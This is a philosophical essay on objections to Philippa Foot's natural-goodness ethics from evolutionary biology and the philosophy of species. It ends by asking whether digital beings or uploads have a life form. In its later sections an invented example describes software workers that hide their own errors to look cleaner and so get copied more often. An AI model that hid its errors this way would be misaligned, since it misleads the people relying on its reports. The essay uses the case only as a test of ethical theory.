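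To find out where the optimum lies, Millum uses the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by not cooperating, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. His example is two people who farm together. Suppose that each gets 3 units of food in a season if both work and 1 if both slack. If only one works, the slacker gets 5 and the worker gets nothing. In a single season, slacking gets you more food whatever the other person does. But suppose you farm together for ten seasons, and your partner works in the first and then copies what you did the season before. If you always work, you get 30 units. If you always slack, you get 5 in the first season and 1 in each of the other nine, which makes 14. You do best by working for nine seasons and slacking in the tenth, when your partner can no longer respond, which gives you 32.

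The best policy here is to cooperate with people who can reward or punish you later and cheat those who can't. Someone who never keeps promises soon has no partners, while someone who always keeps them misses the gains from safe cheating and invites exploitation. Millum concludes that a well-functioning human being, in the evolutionary sense, would be neither entirely vicious nor entirely virtuous.

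Foot could not dismiss Millum's claim as another case of the swift deer that runs into a trap, because the claim is about what is generally advantageous. She did think some promises may be broken, but her exceptions depend on how much is at stake for the people involved, while Millum's depend on whether anyone will find out.

If this mixture of virtue and vice set the standard, we could morally criticise people for being kind to strangers or for failing to take advantage of the vulnerable. Millum considers this absurd and concludes that one of the assumptions behind it is false. He rejects Foot's claim that "good" works in the same way when we evaluate roots and when we evaluate actions.

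Millum admits that his account of how morality evolved is very simplified, and there is evidence that people treat strangers better than it predicts. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In a variety of societies, though not all, people routinely reject offers they consider unfair, even when they play only once, with a stranger. Millum's account predicts that they would take the money. But the leading explanation of why they don't is hardly easier for Foot to accept, and it supplies one of Odenbaugh's main examples.

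### Odenbaugh's dilemma

Odenbaugh uses such cases to argue that Foot's followers cannot have both ordinary morality and naturalism. The argument has four steps:

1. If there are natural norms for human conduct, they must rest on functions of a kind that the natural or social sciences study.
2. The selected-effect account is the only good scientific account of functions that supplies norms.
3. Some immoral human traits have, or could easily have, selected-effect functions.
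4. So Foot's followers must either call those traits good, against our considered moral judgments, or appeal to functions outside the sciences and give up naturalism.

In support of the second step, Odenbaugh compares the selected-effect account with one by the philosopher Robert Cummins. For Cummins, a part's function is whatever it can contribute to some capacity of the larger system. A heart that can't pump contributes nothing to circulation, so on this account it doesn't have the function of pumping and isn't failing to perform it. On the selected-effect account, such a heart can still be defective.

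For the third step, Odenbaugh discusses the hypothesis that sexual coercion is an adaptation in some men. He believes the hypothesis is false, but he thinks it is bad enough for Foot that her view would have to approve of the behaviour if the hypothesis were true. His other case is cultural, because Foot's defenders might say that ethics concerns more than biology. He extends the selected-effect account to customs that people pass on by teaching and imitation.

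Altruistic punishment is the custom of giving up something of one's own to punish someone who treats others unfairly, as players do when they reject a low offer in the ultimatum game. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson modelled how it could spread. Their model has three types of people. Contributors give up something to help their group, defectors take the benefit without contributing, and punishers contribute and also give up something to punish defectors. Within any one group, defectors do best and punishers do worst, so punishers would die out if selection acted only within groups. But groups with fewer defectors tend to win conflicts with other groups and replace them. Punishers also lose less as defectors become rare, because there are fewer people to punish. The simulations began with one group made up entirely of punishers and 127 made up entirely of defectors,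 and ran for 2,000 periods. When the model included punishment, cooperation remained common in larger groups than it did without punishment.

Odenbaugh concludes that if this is how altruistic punishment evolved, its function is to help drive less cooperative groups to extinction. He gives a historical example of selection between groups, though it didn't necessarily work through punishment. The Nuer and the Dinka lived in the same marshes of southern Sudan and used the same technology. But the Nuer could often send twice as many people on a raid as the Dinka because of their customs about cattle, kinship and marriage, which included a bride-price of at least 22 cows. Between 1820 and 1860 they took over Dinka territory, killing the inhabitants or absorbing them. Odenbaugh thinks Foot's followers would have to accept "the Nuer drive other tribes extinct" as a natural-historical judgment.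 Nuer who chose to leave the Dinka alone would then be as defective as Foot's wolf that doesn't join the hunt.

Hursthouse's list of four ends does not obviously help, because one of them is the good functioning of the animal's own social group. Odenbaugh observes that altruistic punishment serves this end by eliminating other groups.

The weak point in the cultural case is Odenbaugh's account of the function. Whenever selection favours one variant, its rivals decline. Slow deer may have died out because swift deer left more young, but the function of speed is to escape predators, not to end the slow deer's line. Likewise, the function of punishment might be to keep people cooperating. Odenbaugh could reasonably answer that in the model cooperative groups spread by defeating others, so success in conflict is part of what selection favoured. But this doesn't establish that extinction is the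 goal, and success in conflict includes defending oneself. The Nuer are also human beings, not a life form of their own, and they absorbed many Dinka into their tribes. Thompson's rule requires a true statement about how the human being lives, and the expansion of one people does not give us one.

None of this rules out customs that spread because they did something terrible. Foot's followers might accept the consequences and revise their moral judgments, as utilitarians sometimes do when they say that we shouldn't buy coffee while the money could do far more good elsewhere. Odenbaugh replies that a revision needs independent support. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers saved Newton's theory by supposing there was another planet, and then they saw Neptune through a telescope. It is hard to think of anything comparable that could confirm that conquest is a virtue.

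### Denying that selection fixes the function

Foot and Thompson would reject Odenbaugh's second step. They use "function" to mean the part that something plays in the present life of a kind, so a disposition doesn't have a function just because it spread through cheating or conquest. Lott (2012) defends this position in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, arguing that a Darwinian account of living things doesn't undermine judgments about life forms and can't replace them. Settegast also thinks Foot's early critics misread her by interpreting her through scientific biology, which made her seem to be trying to reduce ethics to outdated biology.

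Millum knew that Foot rejected the evolutionary reading, but he didn't think she was entitled to reject it. His main argument is that claims about selected effects can be tested. In many species of cricket and katydid, the male gives his mate a bag of food, which might serve to prolong mating or to nourish the young. Biologists traced the origins of the habit and compared the size of the gift with the transfer of sperm, and found that in most crickets the gift serves to prolong mating. Millum complains that neither Foot nor Thompson gives a serious account of how we could settle such a question. He also argues that most of us learned about functions from scientists and so should let scientists correct us, as people did when chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance once thought to explain burning.

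These arguments show that the selected-effect account answers a good question, but not that we are asking that question when we call an owl's eyesight defective. In 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, William Harvey explained what the heart does without needing any hypothesis about the heart's ancestors. Millum could reply that Harvey discovered a function without knowing what made it one, just as people could recognise water before they knew its chemical composition. But then Millum needs a reason to think that selection is what makes something a function in Foot's sense, and the success of experiments on crickets doesn't provide one.

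Anyone who accepts Lott's reply has to explain what makes these functions natural. Odenbaugh calls a standard that does not reduce to anything in the sciences "a form of vitalism". He is also unimpressed by the claim that biologists rely on the concept of a life form whenever they recognise something as alive. On Odenbaugh's reading, the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires because it is useful, without having to accept that beliefs and desires really exist. We might likewise talk about life forms because it is useful, without having to accept that they really exist.

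"Vitalism" is a harsh word for a view that posits no vital force, only an irreducible way of describing organisms. Odenbaugh's second step also leaves out the organisational account, which defines a part's function by what it does now. But Foot's followers can't solve the problem just by adopting that account, because prejudice against outsiders might help to hold a group together today, much as a heart helps to keep a body alive. Rejecting the selected-effects account therefore blocks the argument from history, but an evolved vice may still have a present use.

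### Woodcock's "Achilles' heel"

Woodcock's objection in *Philippa Foot's Virtue Ethics Has an Achilles' Heel* (2006) doesn't depend on the selected-effect account. Woodcock notes that Foot's distinction between functions and adaptations spares her some technical disputes about evolutionary history, but he denies that it lets her ignore what biologists say about how human beings function now.

The relevant biology again concerns cooperation, since a group of altruists is vulnerable to free riders, who accept help and give none. According to Moosavi, Woodcock argues that the most effective ways of keeping free riders out involve xenophobia and other prejudice against outsiders. If so, human beings might need prejudice as bees need stings, because it protects the cooperation they need. Woodcock also cites work by Boyd and Richerson on how punishment can stabilise almost any norm in a sizeable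 group, whether or not the norm does anyone any good. One of his examples is a Micronesian island where social pressure has led people to farm monster yams.

Woodcock presents Foot with a dilemma. If she counts such a disposition as a natural good, her theory approves of something clearly objectionable. If she doesn't, she must be relying on an independent moral standard to "sanitize" the theory. Her appeal to natural facts, which was supposed to provide a basis for ethics, would then be the theory's weakest point. Woodcock thinks Hursthouse has a similar problem. Hursthouse holds that believing human nature to be harmonious "is part of the virtue of hope". Woodcock replies that we could instead believe that our characteristic traits are morally acceptable in some respects and not in others. This would not make us nihilists, but we would need something other than human nature to determine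 which traits are virtues.

Woodcock's objection is stronger than Odenbaugh's because it concerns how people live now. But showing that prejudice protects cooperation effectively doesn't show that human beings need it to live well. Unlike a bee, which has no substitute for her sting, people have other ways to cooperate with strangers, such as promises, contracts, courts and reputations. The victims of prejudice are also human beings, so it is doubtful that a disposition that helps one group at another's expense is a good of the human life form.

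This defence won't cover every case. If there were no substitute, and large groups fell apart unless their members despised somebody, Foot's test would seem to count contempt for outsiders as something human beings need. Her defenders would have to say that living well as a human being takes more than belonging to a group that holds together, and most of them explain what else it takes by appealing to practical reason.

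### The appeal to practical reason

Besides defending Foot's notion of function, Lott argues that human beings characteristically pursue their natural ends through practical reason. As Moosavi explains the argument, a description of the human life form must therefore include an understanding of what justifies an action, which evolutionary psychology doesn't study. Lott thinks that people gain this understanding by acquiring the virtues. He rejects the premise that an empirical account of human behaviour could establish what is naturally good in human beings. Even if selection has made us all inclined to despise outsiders, someone who acts on the inclination may still be ignoring good reasons not to.

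Odenbaugh answers that selection shaped reason too. He uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich, in which our ancestors lived among many edible plants that looked much like a few lethal ones. They would have survived best by treating all such plants as poisonous, even though most of the resulting beliefs were false. On the selected-effect account, the function of this way of thinking would be to produce cautious and mostly false beliefs. Odenbaugh thinks this shows that norms of reasoning and moral norms are in the same position on Foot's view.

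But the example seems to count against the selected-effect account at least as much as against Foot. Someone who examined a harmless plant carefully and concluded that it was harmless would not be reasoning badly, whatever selection had favoured. And to show that selection favoured the cautious rule, we would have to weigh the evidence by ordinary standards, which don't come from what helped our ancestors survive. If selection doesn't set the standard for reasoning about plants, Foot's followers can fairly ask why it should set the standard for reasoning about what to do.

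Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*, argue that many critics have misunderstood how facts about the life form bear on reasons. These critics take Foot to hold that we ought to be good human beings, and so our actions should aim to further the way of life characteristic of our kind. They then ask why anyone should care, since being a good thing of one's kind is not always desirable. We can sensibly say, for example, that some land mines are defective and that this is how they should be.

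Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that Foot never makes the claim about what we should aim at. Suppose someone helped you get a job. You should thank them because they helped you. Foot brings in the human life form only to explain why their help is a reason for gratitude, which is a different question. Hlobil and Nieswandt quote the philosopher Anselm Müller, who takes her to mean that good reasons are those that people have to act on "where a society of human beings is to get on well". You can have a good reason to say thank you without knowing this, just as you can draw an inference correctly without being able to prove that it is valid.

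This answers one crude version of the objection from evolved vice. A man who cheats strangers can't justify himself by pointing out that selection produced people like him, since Foot doesn't treat conformity to human nature as a reason for doing anything. But a critic can raise the problem again at the other level. If the human life form determines what counts as a good reason, and cheating when nobody is watching belongs to that life form, then "nobody will find out" would be a good reason to cheat. Hlobil and Nieswandt mainly address why anyone should be a good human being, and the distinction between the two questions doesn't by itself establish what the life form contains.

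They think we can't pick out flourishing human beings to study unless we already know a good deal about what is a reason for what. We get this knowledge from our upbringing. Empirical research can add to it, for example by identifying people's emotional and social needs, but the research has to start from what we already know. So an investigator can't simply observe that people cheat strangers and enter this in the natural history as part of how human beings live well.

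The drawback is that the description of the life form relies on moral knowledge from the start, which is close to what Woodcock alleged. Hlobil and Nieswandt can deny that the standard is independent of human nature, since on their view human nature determines what good human reasoning is, even if we need some moral knowledge to describe that nature. They also accept that a similar species could have evolved instead of ours, and that a different standard might have applied to its members' reasoning.

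Jordan answers Woodcock more directly, granting that Foot's normative standard is not grounded in what is empirically typical of human beings but denying that this is fatal to her project. This seems the right point to dispute, because Thompson never meant natural-historical judgments to report what is typical. Foot's followers must then explain what is still natural about the standard.

### What is left of naturalism

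Moosavi argues that this question lies behind the evolutionary objections generally, and reconstructs them as a single dilemma about a short argument:

1. Norms of natural goodness are natural.
2. Norms of moral goodness are norms of natural goodness in human beings.
3. So norms of moral goodness are natural.

If we define natural goodness as evolutionary function, the first premise is safe, but the second is probably false, because moral virtue is unlikely to coincide with whatever selection favoured. If we instead define natural goodness to fit our moral judgments, the second premise is safe, but the first is in doubt. Moosavi thinks FitzPatrick's argument about elephant seals raises the same difficulty, because biological functions in other animals need not serve anything that could be continuous with moral virtue.

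On this reconstruction, showing that the research on evolved vices is poor doesn't help much, though some of it may well be. Better research probably wouldn't match our moral judgments either. Most of us also don't think that the value of justice depends on what biologists discover about its advantages. Lott's appeal to practical reason is consistent with this, but Moosavi thinks he mistakes the problem for one about knowledge. The critics can accept that virtuous people know how to live and still ask why what they know should count as a fact about nature.

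Moosavi proposes splitting the first premise in two. The first part is that plants and other animals have norms of natural goodness, and that these are natural. The second is that human norms are of the same kind, and so are natural too. Foot's followers then don't have to derive justice from a morally neutral description of human beings, which critics keep asking them to do, but they must show that an owl or an oak has a way of flourishing that isn't just the replication of its genes.

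Moosavi thinks that to do this, they should stop keeping their distance from biology. Some recent theorists treat whole organisms, which can adjust as they develop, as the main agents of evolution instead of genes. If their approach succeeds, it may support something like Foot's view of plants and animals, though not necessarily Thompson's version of it. If it fails, we would lose the link between human goodness and the goodness of other living things, but we would still have our reasons to be just.

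The claim that human norms are of the same kind as an owl's is also open to question. An owl's eyesight is judged by its role in the life of owls, but the reasoning that is supposed to filter out our evolved vices might be judged by standards for all rational agents. Moosavi acknowledges that Foot's followers still have to rule this out by showing how the rest of human life helps determine what good human reasoning is.

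## Which standard applies when selection changes the life form

Both sides in the dispute about evolved vices assumed that the human life form stays much the same while we find out what belongs to it. Under strong selection that may be false. A trait that was a defect in an ancestor may be normal in its descendants, and someone judging an individual partway through the change needs to know which standard to apply.

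### Workers that conceal their errors

In an invented example, a large population of software workers writes code for a company. Each worker checks its own output and reports the errors it finds, and other workers repair the faulty code before anyone builds on it. A scheduling program copies workers to make the next generation, slightly favouring those with clean records. Then a variant appears that finds its errors as the others do but conceals them. Its record looks cleaner, so the scheduler makes 5 per cent more copies of it per generation than of a worker that reports. Concealers start at 1 per cent of the population.

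It is easiest to follow the odds, meaning the number of concealers for each reporter. They start at 1 to 99. Since each concealer leaves 1.05 copies for every one that a reporter leaves, the odds multiply by 1.05 in each generation:

odds after n generations = (1/99) × 1.05ⁿ

Concealers become the majority in generation 95, when the odds first exceed 1. This requires 1.05ⁿ to exceed 99, so n must be greater than 94.2. They pass 99 per cent of the population in generation 189, when the odds first exceed 99. This requires 1.05ⁿ to exceed 99 × 99, or 9,801, so n must be greater than 188.4.

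| Generation | Concealers per reporter | Concealers as a share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 10.4% |
| 95 | 1.04 | 51.0% |
| 140 | 9.4 | 90.3% |
| 189 | 102 | 99.0% |

We can assume for now that these workers have a life form, though this is disputable. At the start, "the worker reports its errors" is a true natural-historical judgment, and reporting plays a part in how workers live. By Thompson's rule, the early workers that conceal their errors are therefore defective. Someone who first observed the workers at generation 189 would find that nearly every one conceals its errors. Either these workers have become sound members of a new form, or 99 per cent of the population is defective.

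### Why counting does not settle it

Concealers become the majority in generation 95, when their share rises from 49.8 to 51.0 per cent. On Thompson's view, this alone does not change the standard, because a life form is not defined by what most of its members do.

A trait also does not become the standard for a life form just because 99 per cent of its members have it. Lockhart and Lott extend their point about three-legged armadillos to a study in the journal *Cell* that describes a protein mesh in the red blood cells of pigs. If a disease deformed this mesh in 99 per cent of pigs, the researchers would have no reason to retract their description.

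If we can't tell from the numbers which standard applies, we have to look at the role reporting and concealing play in the rest of the workers' lives, because two quite different histories could produce the same numbers.

In one history, the workers keep relying on reports. They build on code they believe is sound, the hidden faults accumulate, and projects fail more and more often. The workers' other activities still need the reports that concealers withhold, so a concealer in generation 1, 50, 95 or 189 is a defective member of the old form, and the last reporters are not defective even though they are rare.

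In the other history, workers begin to test all the code they receive. In generation 1, when others still rely on the reports, a concealer is defective. For part of the time between generations 1 and 60, some workers test the code while others rely on reports, and neither "defective" nor "sound" describes a concealer well. By generation 60 nobody reads the reports, and a worker that stops to write one only holds up the others. Concealers are still fewer than one in six, but they already have a good claim to be sound members of a new form. By generations 95 and 189 they are plainly sound, though not because of their numbers.

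Thompson compares a life form with a language "that physical matter can speak", and languages change without a set date on which the old standard stops applying. "Nice" once meant "foolish", and using it to mean "pleasant" was at one time a mistake. But a linguist can tell whether the meaning has changed largely from how most speakers use the word. Thompson rejects that method for life forms, and *The Representation of Life* doesn't explain what has to happen for a crested kind of bird to stop being crested.

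### Lewens on rival descriptions

Tim Lewens thinks the trouble extends beyond forms in transition. In *Species natures* (2020), he points out that Foot and Thompson can't appeal to statistics or past selection to explain what makes one natural-historical judgment true and its rival false, since they have rejected both as the basis of these judgments. He doubts that anything else could do this.

One of his examples is whether the human being lives to 60 or to 110. Hardly anyone reaches 110, but hardly any umbrella jelly eggs become adults either, so perhaps most people fall short of the human life cycle. He also imagines two naturalists who disagree about whether it is characteristic of chimpanzees to kill newborns. Each can dismiss the chimpanzees that don't fit their account as malfunctioning, so several incompatible natural histories might fit everything they observe. Similarly, three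 people who studied the software workers in generation 95 might write that the worker reports its errors, that it conceals them, or that it does one or the other. Even Eckert (2025), who is sympathetic to the Aristotelian tradition, accepts that appeals to human nature are underdetermined, because people disagree so much about what counts as natural.

In reply, Lockhart and Lott separate two questions that Lewens conflates: what makes a judgment about a life form true, and how we can know that it is true. For each question, they also separate the general worry from the worry about hard cases.

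They give a deliberately plain account of what makes the judgments true. "The zebra's kidneys help balance the amount of fluid in its body" is true because there are zebras, they have kidneys, and balancing fluid is something the kidneys do in a zebra's life. "The zebra's kidneys store sperm" is false because no such process exists. Assuming that only statistics or evolutionary history could supply the facts presupposes that Foot and Thompson are wrong.

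Both of the proposed judgments about the human life span are false, because no specific age is characteristic of human beings. Many true judgments give a range. Sea otters have between 600,000 and 1,000,000 hair follicles per square inch, so an otter with 900,000 is not defective for having fewer than a million. An otter with 100,000 would be defective, and would presumably struggle to keep warm. Other judgments are conditional, saying that these animals do F in one kind of environment and G in another. Lockhart and Lott also accept that some very fine-grained questions about a life form may have no answer, but it would not follow that there is no fact about whether human beings have one heart or twelve.

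On how we know, they reconstruct Lewens's argument like this:

1. We observe only individual organisms, never life forms.
2. Judgments about life forms are general.
3. This generality is not statistical, and evolutionary theory doesn't support it.
4. So our observations never fully justify these judgments.

They reject the first step. Suppose an ornithologist sees an unfamiliar bird swoop down and seize a mouse. To see this as hunting is already to see the bird as an animal of some kind that lives in some way, so even one sighting can support a tentative judgment about how "this sort of bird" gets its food. Later sightings may correct it. The naturalist keeps using a rough idea of the kind to interpret individuals, and using individuals to improve the idea. Someone could insist that chimpanzees fly and that every chimpanzee we have seen is defective, but being able to say this doesn't make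 it as reasonable as what primatologists believe.

Chimpanzee infanticide is harder to explain. In 1999, the primatologists Adam Arcadi and Richard Wrangham reviewed the known cases and found that the killings varied so much that no explanation clearly fitted. The killers acted alone or in groups, and they ate only some of the victims. In 2020, Adriana Lowe and colleagues tested four hypotheses against 24 years of records from a community in Uganda's Budongo Forest. If the chimpanzees killed for meat, they should have eaten their victims completely. If males killed infants so that the mothers would be ready to mate sooner, they should have spared their own offspring and left the mothers uninjured. The records gave most support to the mating hypothesis.

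Biologists call this explanation "sexual selection", but Lockhart and Lott point out that it describes what the killing does in the lives of male chimpanzees now. It therefore has the form of one of Thompson's judgments, that male chimpanzees do this in order to reproduce sooner. The earlier uncertainty came from ignorance, and more observation reduced it.

This answer works well for chimpanzees, and much of it carries over to the software workers. Projects with many concealers should fail more often than projects with few if reports still matter, but not if testing has replaced them. The comparison with otters also helps with the suggestion that the worker "reports or conceals". Otters can differ in how many hairs they have without being defective, because all the numbers in the normal range keep them warm. Reporting and concealing do the same job only if the errors get repaired either way.

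The chimpanzee case also raises a problem for the reply. If killing infants can have a role in chimpanzee life because it helps males reproduce, an observer might write that the worker conceals its errors in order to get more copies. Nobody could write this about "the worker" in generation 1, when only a few workers conceal errors, but it would be harder to exclude later. Lockhart and Lott could insist that a description must also account for the shared work that concealment damages, but they don't say how to weigh a role in reproduction against a role in the life of the group. Until someone does, two careful observers might agree about what every worker does and why, and still write different natural histories.

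### Are we projecting life forms?

Lewens proposes that life forms are a tool of research. He imagines an embryologist faced with a mass of sperm and eggs. Many never combine, and many embryos die early or develop in unusual ways. Nobody could explain each outcome separately, so the embryologist picks certain outcomes as the end-points of proper development and studies how embryos reach or miss them. Biology can't do without such reference points, but on Lewens's view we project them onto nature. He writes that "there are no life forms. There are only token organisms with spectacular variability". He also draws on psychological work on "folk essentialism", the common tendency to suppose that members of a kind share a hidden nature. If people have this tendency, we should expect life forms to seem real to us whether or not they are.

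Lockhart and Lott object that the embryologist's story already assumes life forms, because "sperm" and "egg" name parts with a role in the life of some kind of organism. Lewens grants, for the sake of argument, Thompson's claim that we can't recognise anything as alive without some idea of its life form. But then we can't begin with a varied collection of organisms and add the forms afterwards, because without the forms we couldn't have recognised the organisms. A more thorough sceptic could say that organisms are projections too, and that nature contains no real difference between a plant and a rock. Lockhart and Lott admit that Foot and Thompson may be unable to rule this out, but they think the sceptic has the burden of proof, and that the position is no more a problem for Foot than for anyone else who believes in living things.

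The objection works against the claim that there are no life forms at all. It is less effective against the more modest claim that organisms always belong to some form, but that during a transition we partly choose which one to use in describing them. In generation 95, an engineer who wanted to know why projects were failing might treat reporting as the reference point, while one who wanted to predict next month's output might not. Both could accept that the workers had a form. This view is uncomfortable for Foot, because whether a concealer was defective would then depend partly on what the engineer was trying to find out.

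### Species without essences

The philosopher David Hull argued from the 1960s onwards that evolving species have no essences, meaning traits that all and only their members have and that make them members. Selection works on variation, and a trait that every member happens to share may later disappear without the species ending. Following the biologist Michael Ghiselin, Hull came to think that a species is like a single family, with a beginning and an end, and is not a class of similar things. On this view, any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from, but an animal on another planet that looked exactly like a tiger would not be a tiger, because it would not share tigers' ancestry.

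Philip Kitcher disagreed with Hull about this last point but not about essences. In a 1984 article, he argued that biologists can legitimately sort organisms into species by interbreeding, ancestry or shared structure, and that the right method depends on what they want to explain. One of his examples was a whiptail lizard that arose when two other species interbred. He thought that if it died out and the same cross produced it again, biologists could reasonably say that the species had returned, although on Hull's view the second lineage would be a new species. He later argued that biology doesn't single out a set of essential human traits on which to build a theory of the human good.

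These arguments do less damage to Foot than they seem to, because natural-historical judgments allow for exceptions and so don't require a trait that all and only the members share. Odenbaugh, otherwise a severe critic, also thinks the charge of species essentialism against her fails. But Hull's positive view, that species are lineages, creates a different problem. Every concealer descends from reporters, so on this view a concealer in generation 189 may well belong to the same species as its ancestors. That doesn't determine whether it ought to report its errors, because ancestry can settle which family an individual belongs to without settling how members of the family live. Kitcher's pluralism adds a further difficulty, because we could group the workers by the code they inherited, by the workers they exchange code with or by the work they do, and these groups need not coincide.

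Richard Boyd gave an account of natural kinds that doesn't require essences. He held that a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. In a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding, shared patterns of development and common selection pressures. No single property is necessary for membership, borderline members can be expected, and the cluster can change over time while the kind remains the same.

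Boyd's account fits the software workers well. The scheduler's rule is one of the mechanisms that hold their traits together, and as it makes more copies of concealers, concealment gradually joins the cluster. But the account explains why we can make reliable predictions about members of a kind, and those predictions depend largely on which traits usually occur together. A chronic disease that affected nearly every pig could therefore join the cluster too. So Boyd can explain how a kind of worker can change, but Foot would still need to explain which of its traits set the standard.

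Lewens was harsher in earlier work on human enhancement, where he argued that Aristotelian species natures have no basis in biological fact, and that human nature, on a conception that does have such a basis, has often changed in our history. He also thinks human nature offers no guidance. Foot has to reject that claim, though she can accept that human nature has changed.

### Woodcock's mutants, aliens and dragon

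The early concealers are mutants, and Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, argues that mutants are awkward for Foot in general. Meerkats post sentinels that give an alarm call when they see a predator. A few of their ancestors must have begun doing this before it was characteristic of their kind. It seems odd to say that the same trait made those animals defective and makes their descendants sound. The same problem arises for every characteristic trait, since each was once unusual.

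Foot appears to accept the result, because she ties descriptions of a species to a particular time. Woodcock finds this hard to believe when the mutation is plainly beneficial. The alternative is to revise the description of the life form, which is easy if a meerkat merely calls louder than others. It is harder with the first vervet monkey to give a special call for eagles, because that call was a new way of avoiding predators. Foot's followers can't simply count whatever raises fitness as an improvement.

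Some of the oddity disappears because Foot evaluates a trait by its part in a way of life. An alarm call does little good among animals that ignore it and a great deal among animals that run for cover, so the same call can reasonably be judged differently in each group. Likewise, a worker that conceals its errors can reasonably be judged differently once the others start testing everything. It is still odd for the verdict to change when nothing relevant in the individual's life has changed.

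Woodcock tests the view by imagining Martians who reason about what to do much as we do. If human norms come from the human life form, they don't bind Martians, who might then seem to be under no requirement of justice or honesty. Foot's followers could reply that the same norms bind every rational being, but this is Kantian ethics, which derives moral requirements from rational agency as such and not from life forms. Woodcock thinks it would be better to reply that each species has its own norms, and that these will overlap where the species live in similar ways. This reply also implies that if concealers really became a new life form, the old form's standard would no longer apply to them.

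Woodcock's last case is Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*, who believes that he is turning into a being greater than a man. Woodcock takes the reply to the mutants to imply that we ultimately write the descriptions of life forms ourselves. If so, it is unclear why Dolarhyde may not write one in which killing people is what red dragons do. Pointing to his human genes would settle the matter, but Foot's followers have insisted that biological data aren't decisive. So Woodcock gives them three unattractive options. They can let empirical facts fix the form and leave the mutant case unanswered, appeal to rational agency and become Kantians, or leave room for interpretation and be unable to condemn Dolarhyde.

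I̶t̶ seems too quick to say that we are the authors.

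## Whether digital descendants would have a life form

The software workers that concealed their errors were only assumed to have a life form. If they had none, a worker that concealed its errors might be rare, bad for business or likely to multiply, but it could not be defective as the kind of thing it is. Selection could not change the standard for such workers either, because they would not have one. The worry about competition therefore depends on whether digital beings can be the subjects of natural-historical judgments.

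### The signs of life

Software could meet several of the criteria biologists use for life without being alive. *The Representation of Life* takes a list of such criteria from Helena Curtis's textbook *Biology* (1979), according to which living things are highly organised and adapted, keep themselves in a steady state, grow and develop, take energy from their surroundings and convert it, respond to stimuli, and reproduce. A data centre already does several of these things, and nobody supposes that it is alive.

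Thompson finds much the same trouble with one item after another. A fresh corpse is about as highly organised as the animal was a minute earlier. Sunlight warms asphalt and also sets off photosynthesis in a leaf. Chemistry alone doesn't mark the difference we want to draw between the leaf responding and the asphalt merely getting hot. Suppose a biochemist describing photosynthesis has reached an intermediate compound, and we ask what happens next. Chemically, that depends on whether an enzyme arrives, the temperature drops towards absolute zero, or the whole thing falls into a vat of acid. The biochemist answers that the enzyme splits the compound, because that is what happens in the life of a plant.

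Reproduction matters most here, since software is so easy to copy. Curtis says living things make more of themselves, and Thompson asks, more of what? If we require only that a thing can give rise to others like it in suitable surroundings, almost anything qualifies. There must be many chemicals that yield more of themselves in the right vat of other chemicals, and from the point of view of physics "a text in a scrivener's shop is like an amoeba in the sea". A photograph that millions of people share online is a more recent example. These cases lack a connection between the thing and the circumstances in which it multiplies. A dandelion seed lands on good soil by luck, but the dandelion makes so many seeds that it is no accident when some land well. The photograph does nothing comparable to bring about its own copying.

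Citing DNA doesn't explain what life is, any more than pointing at a few gorillas and turnips would. Perhaps nothing in the universe could live without DNA, and a probe looking for life on Mars might sensibly test for it. But Thompson thinks this would show only how few materials in the physical world can support life.

So an item on the list either names a physical feature, which doesn't belong in an account of what life is, or uses a word like "organised" or "responds" in a sense specific to living things, which is circular. Adding "self-", as in "self-reproducing", doesn't remove the circularity. A bird can leave a baseball stadium by flying out or by being hit out with a bat. We can say that the bird moves itself only in the first case, but that is the difference we wanted to explain.

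On Thompson's account, a thing is an organism if we can truly describe it as "this S", where S is a kind that has a natural history. So a lack of DNA doesn't rule software out, but the ability to multiply isn't enough to make it an organism.

### Techniques and life forms

The difficulty is that we can also make timeless general statements about techniques and machines. For example, tanners put hides in a lye bath to harden the leather. "First one does this, then one does that" describes how to bake bread, much as "first this happens, then that happens" describes the embryo of a crane. Neither is about a particular loaf or crane.

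Thompson distinguishes descriptions of techniques from descriptions of life forms by what their truth depends on. A description of a technique is true only if somebody makes or has made that judgment, or at least some others that belong with it. A technique nobody has thought of is merely possible. But cranes developed in their eggs long before anyone described the process, and "unrecognized life-forms are common".

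In *The differences between natural and artificial life*, Gecow (2010) denies that there is a threshold between artefacts and the parts of living things. Gecow argues that a non-human observer would give a car the same status as a bird's nest, an anthill or a snail's shell, and that the same reasoning extends to teeth, bones and the heart, with no place to stop. This is a good argument against defining an artefact as something that a living thing produces for a purpose. But Thompson's distinction doesn't depend on who produced what. A lye bath is part of tanning only if somebody has thought of tanning, whereas a snail's shell protects the snail even if nobody has ever thought about shells.

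Digital descendants could fall on either side of this distinction. A program that sorts a list is plainly a technique. The harder cases are an uploaded person, an AI system that people built for a job but did not write line by line, and a population that has multiplied and changed without a designer.

### An uploaded human mind

An upload would be a program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person did. The best argument that it has a life form is that it shares the human one.

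Sunday Grève (2023) argues in *Artificial Forms of Life* that a machine could share the human form of life. The argument starts from an imaginary history in which humans have always lived with roughly equal numbers of humanoid robots, and no one notices a difference for thousands of years. The robots digest their food, sleep, grow up and mix with humans at every level of society, and perhaps differ only in their nervous systems. People in that world would use "human", "intelligent" and "alive" for both groups, because these words developed to refer to whatever the members of their society share. If they then found silicon in some heads, neither group would have good reason to infer that the other had never really thought or felt anything.

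Sunday Grève adds that our own psychological words also developed among people who knew almost nothing about brains, so they should apply to such robots too. If your best friend's head popped open over dinner to reveal wires, and they calmly explained the situation, would you decide that they had never been conscious? The philosopher John Searle held that if we found no brain, we should conclude that we had been talking to "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Sunday Grève attributes this reaction largely to bias in favour of our own kind.

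The argument deliberately demands a lot of the machine, which has to sweat, get drunk and go through puberty, and can't have a far better memory than ours. It therefore supports the case for robots that live among us more than the case for an upload in a data centre. It also uses Wittgenstein's notion of a form of life, which Sunday Grève explains as a pattern of activity, and it leaves open whether the machines are alive. Thompson can't leave this open, because on his account anything that bears the human life form is a living human being.

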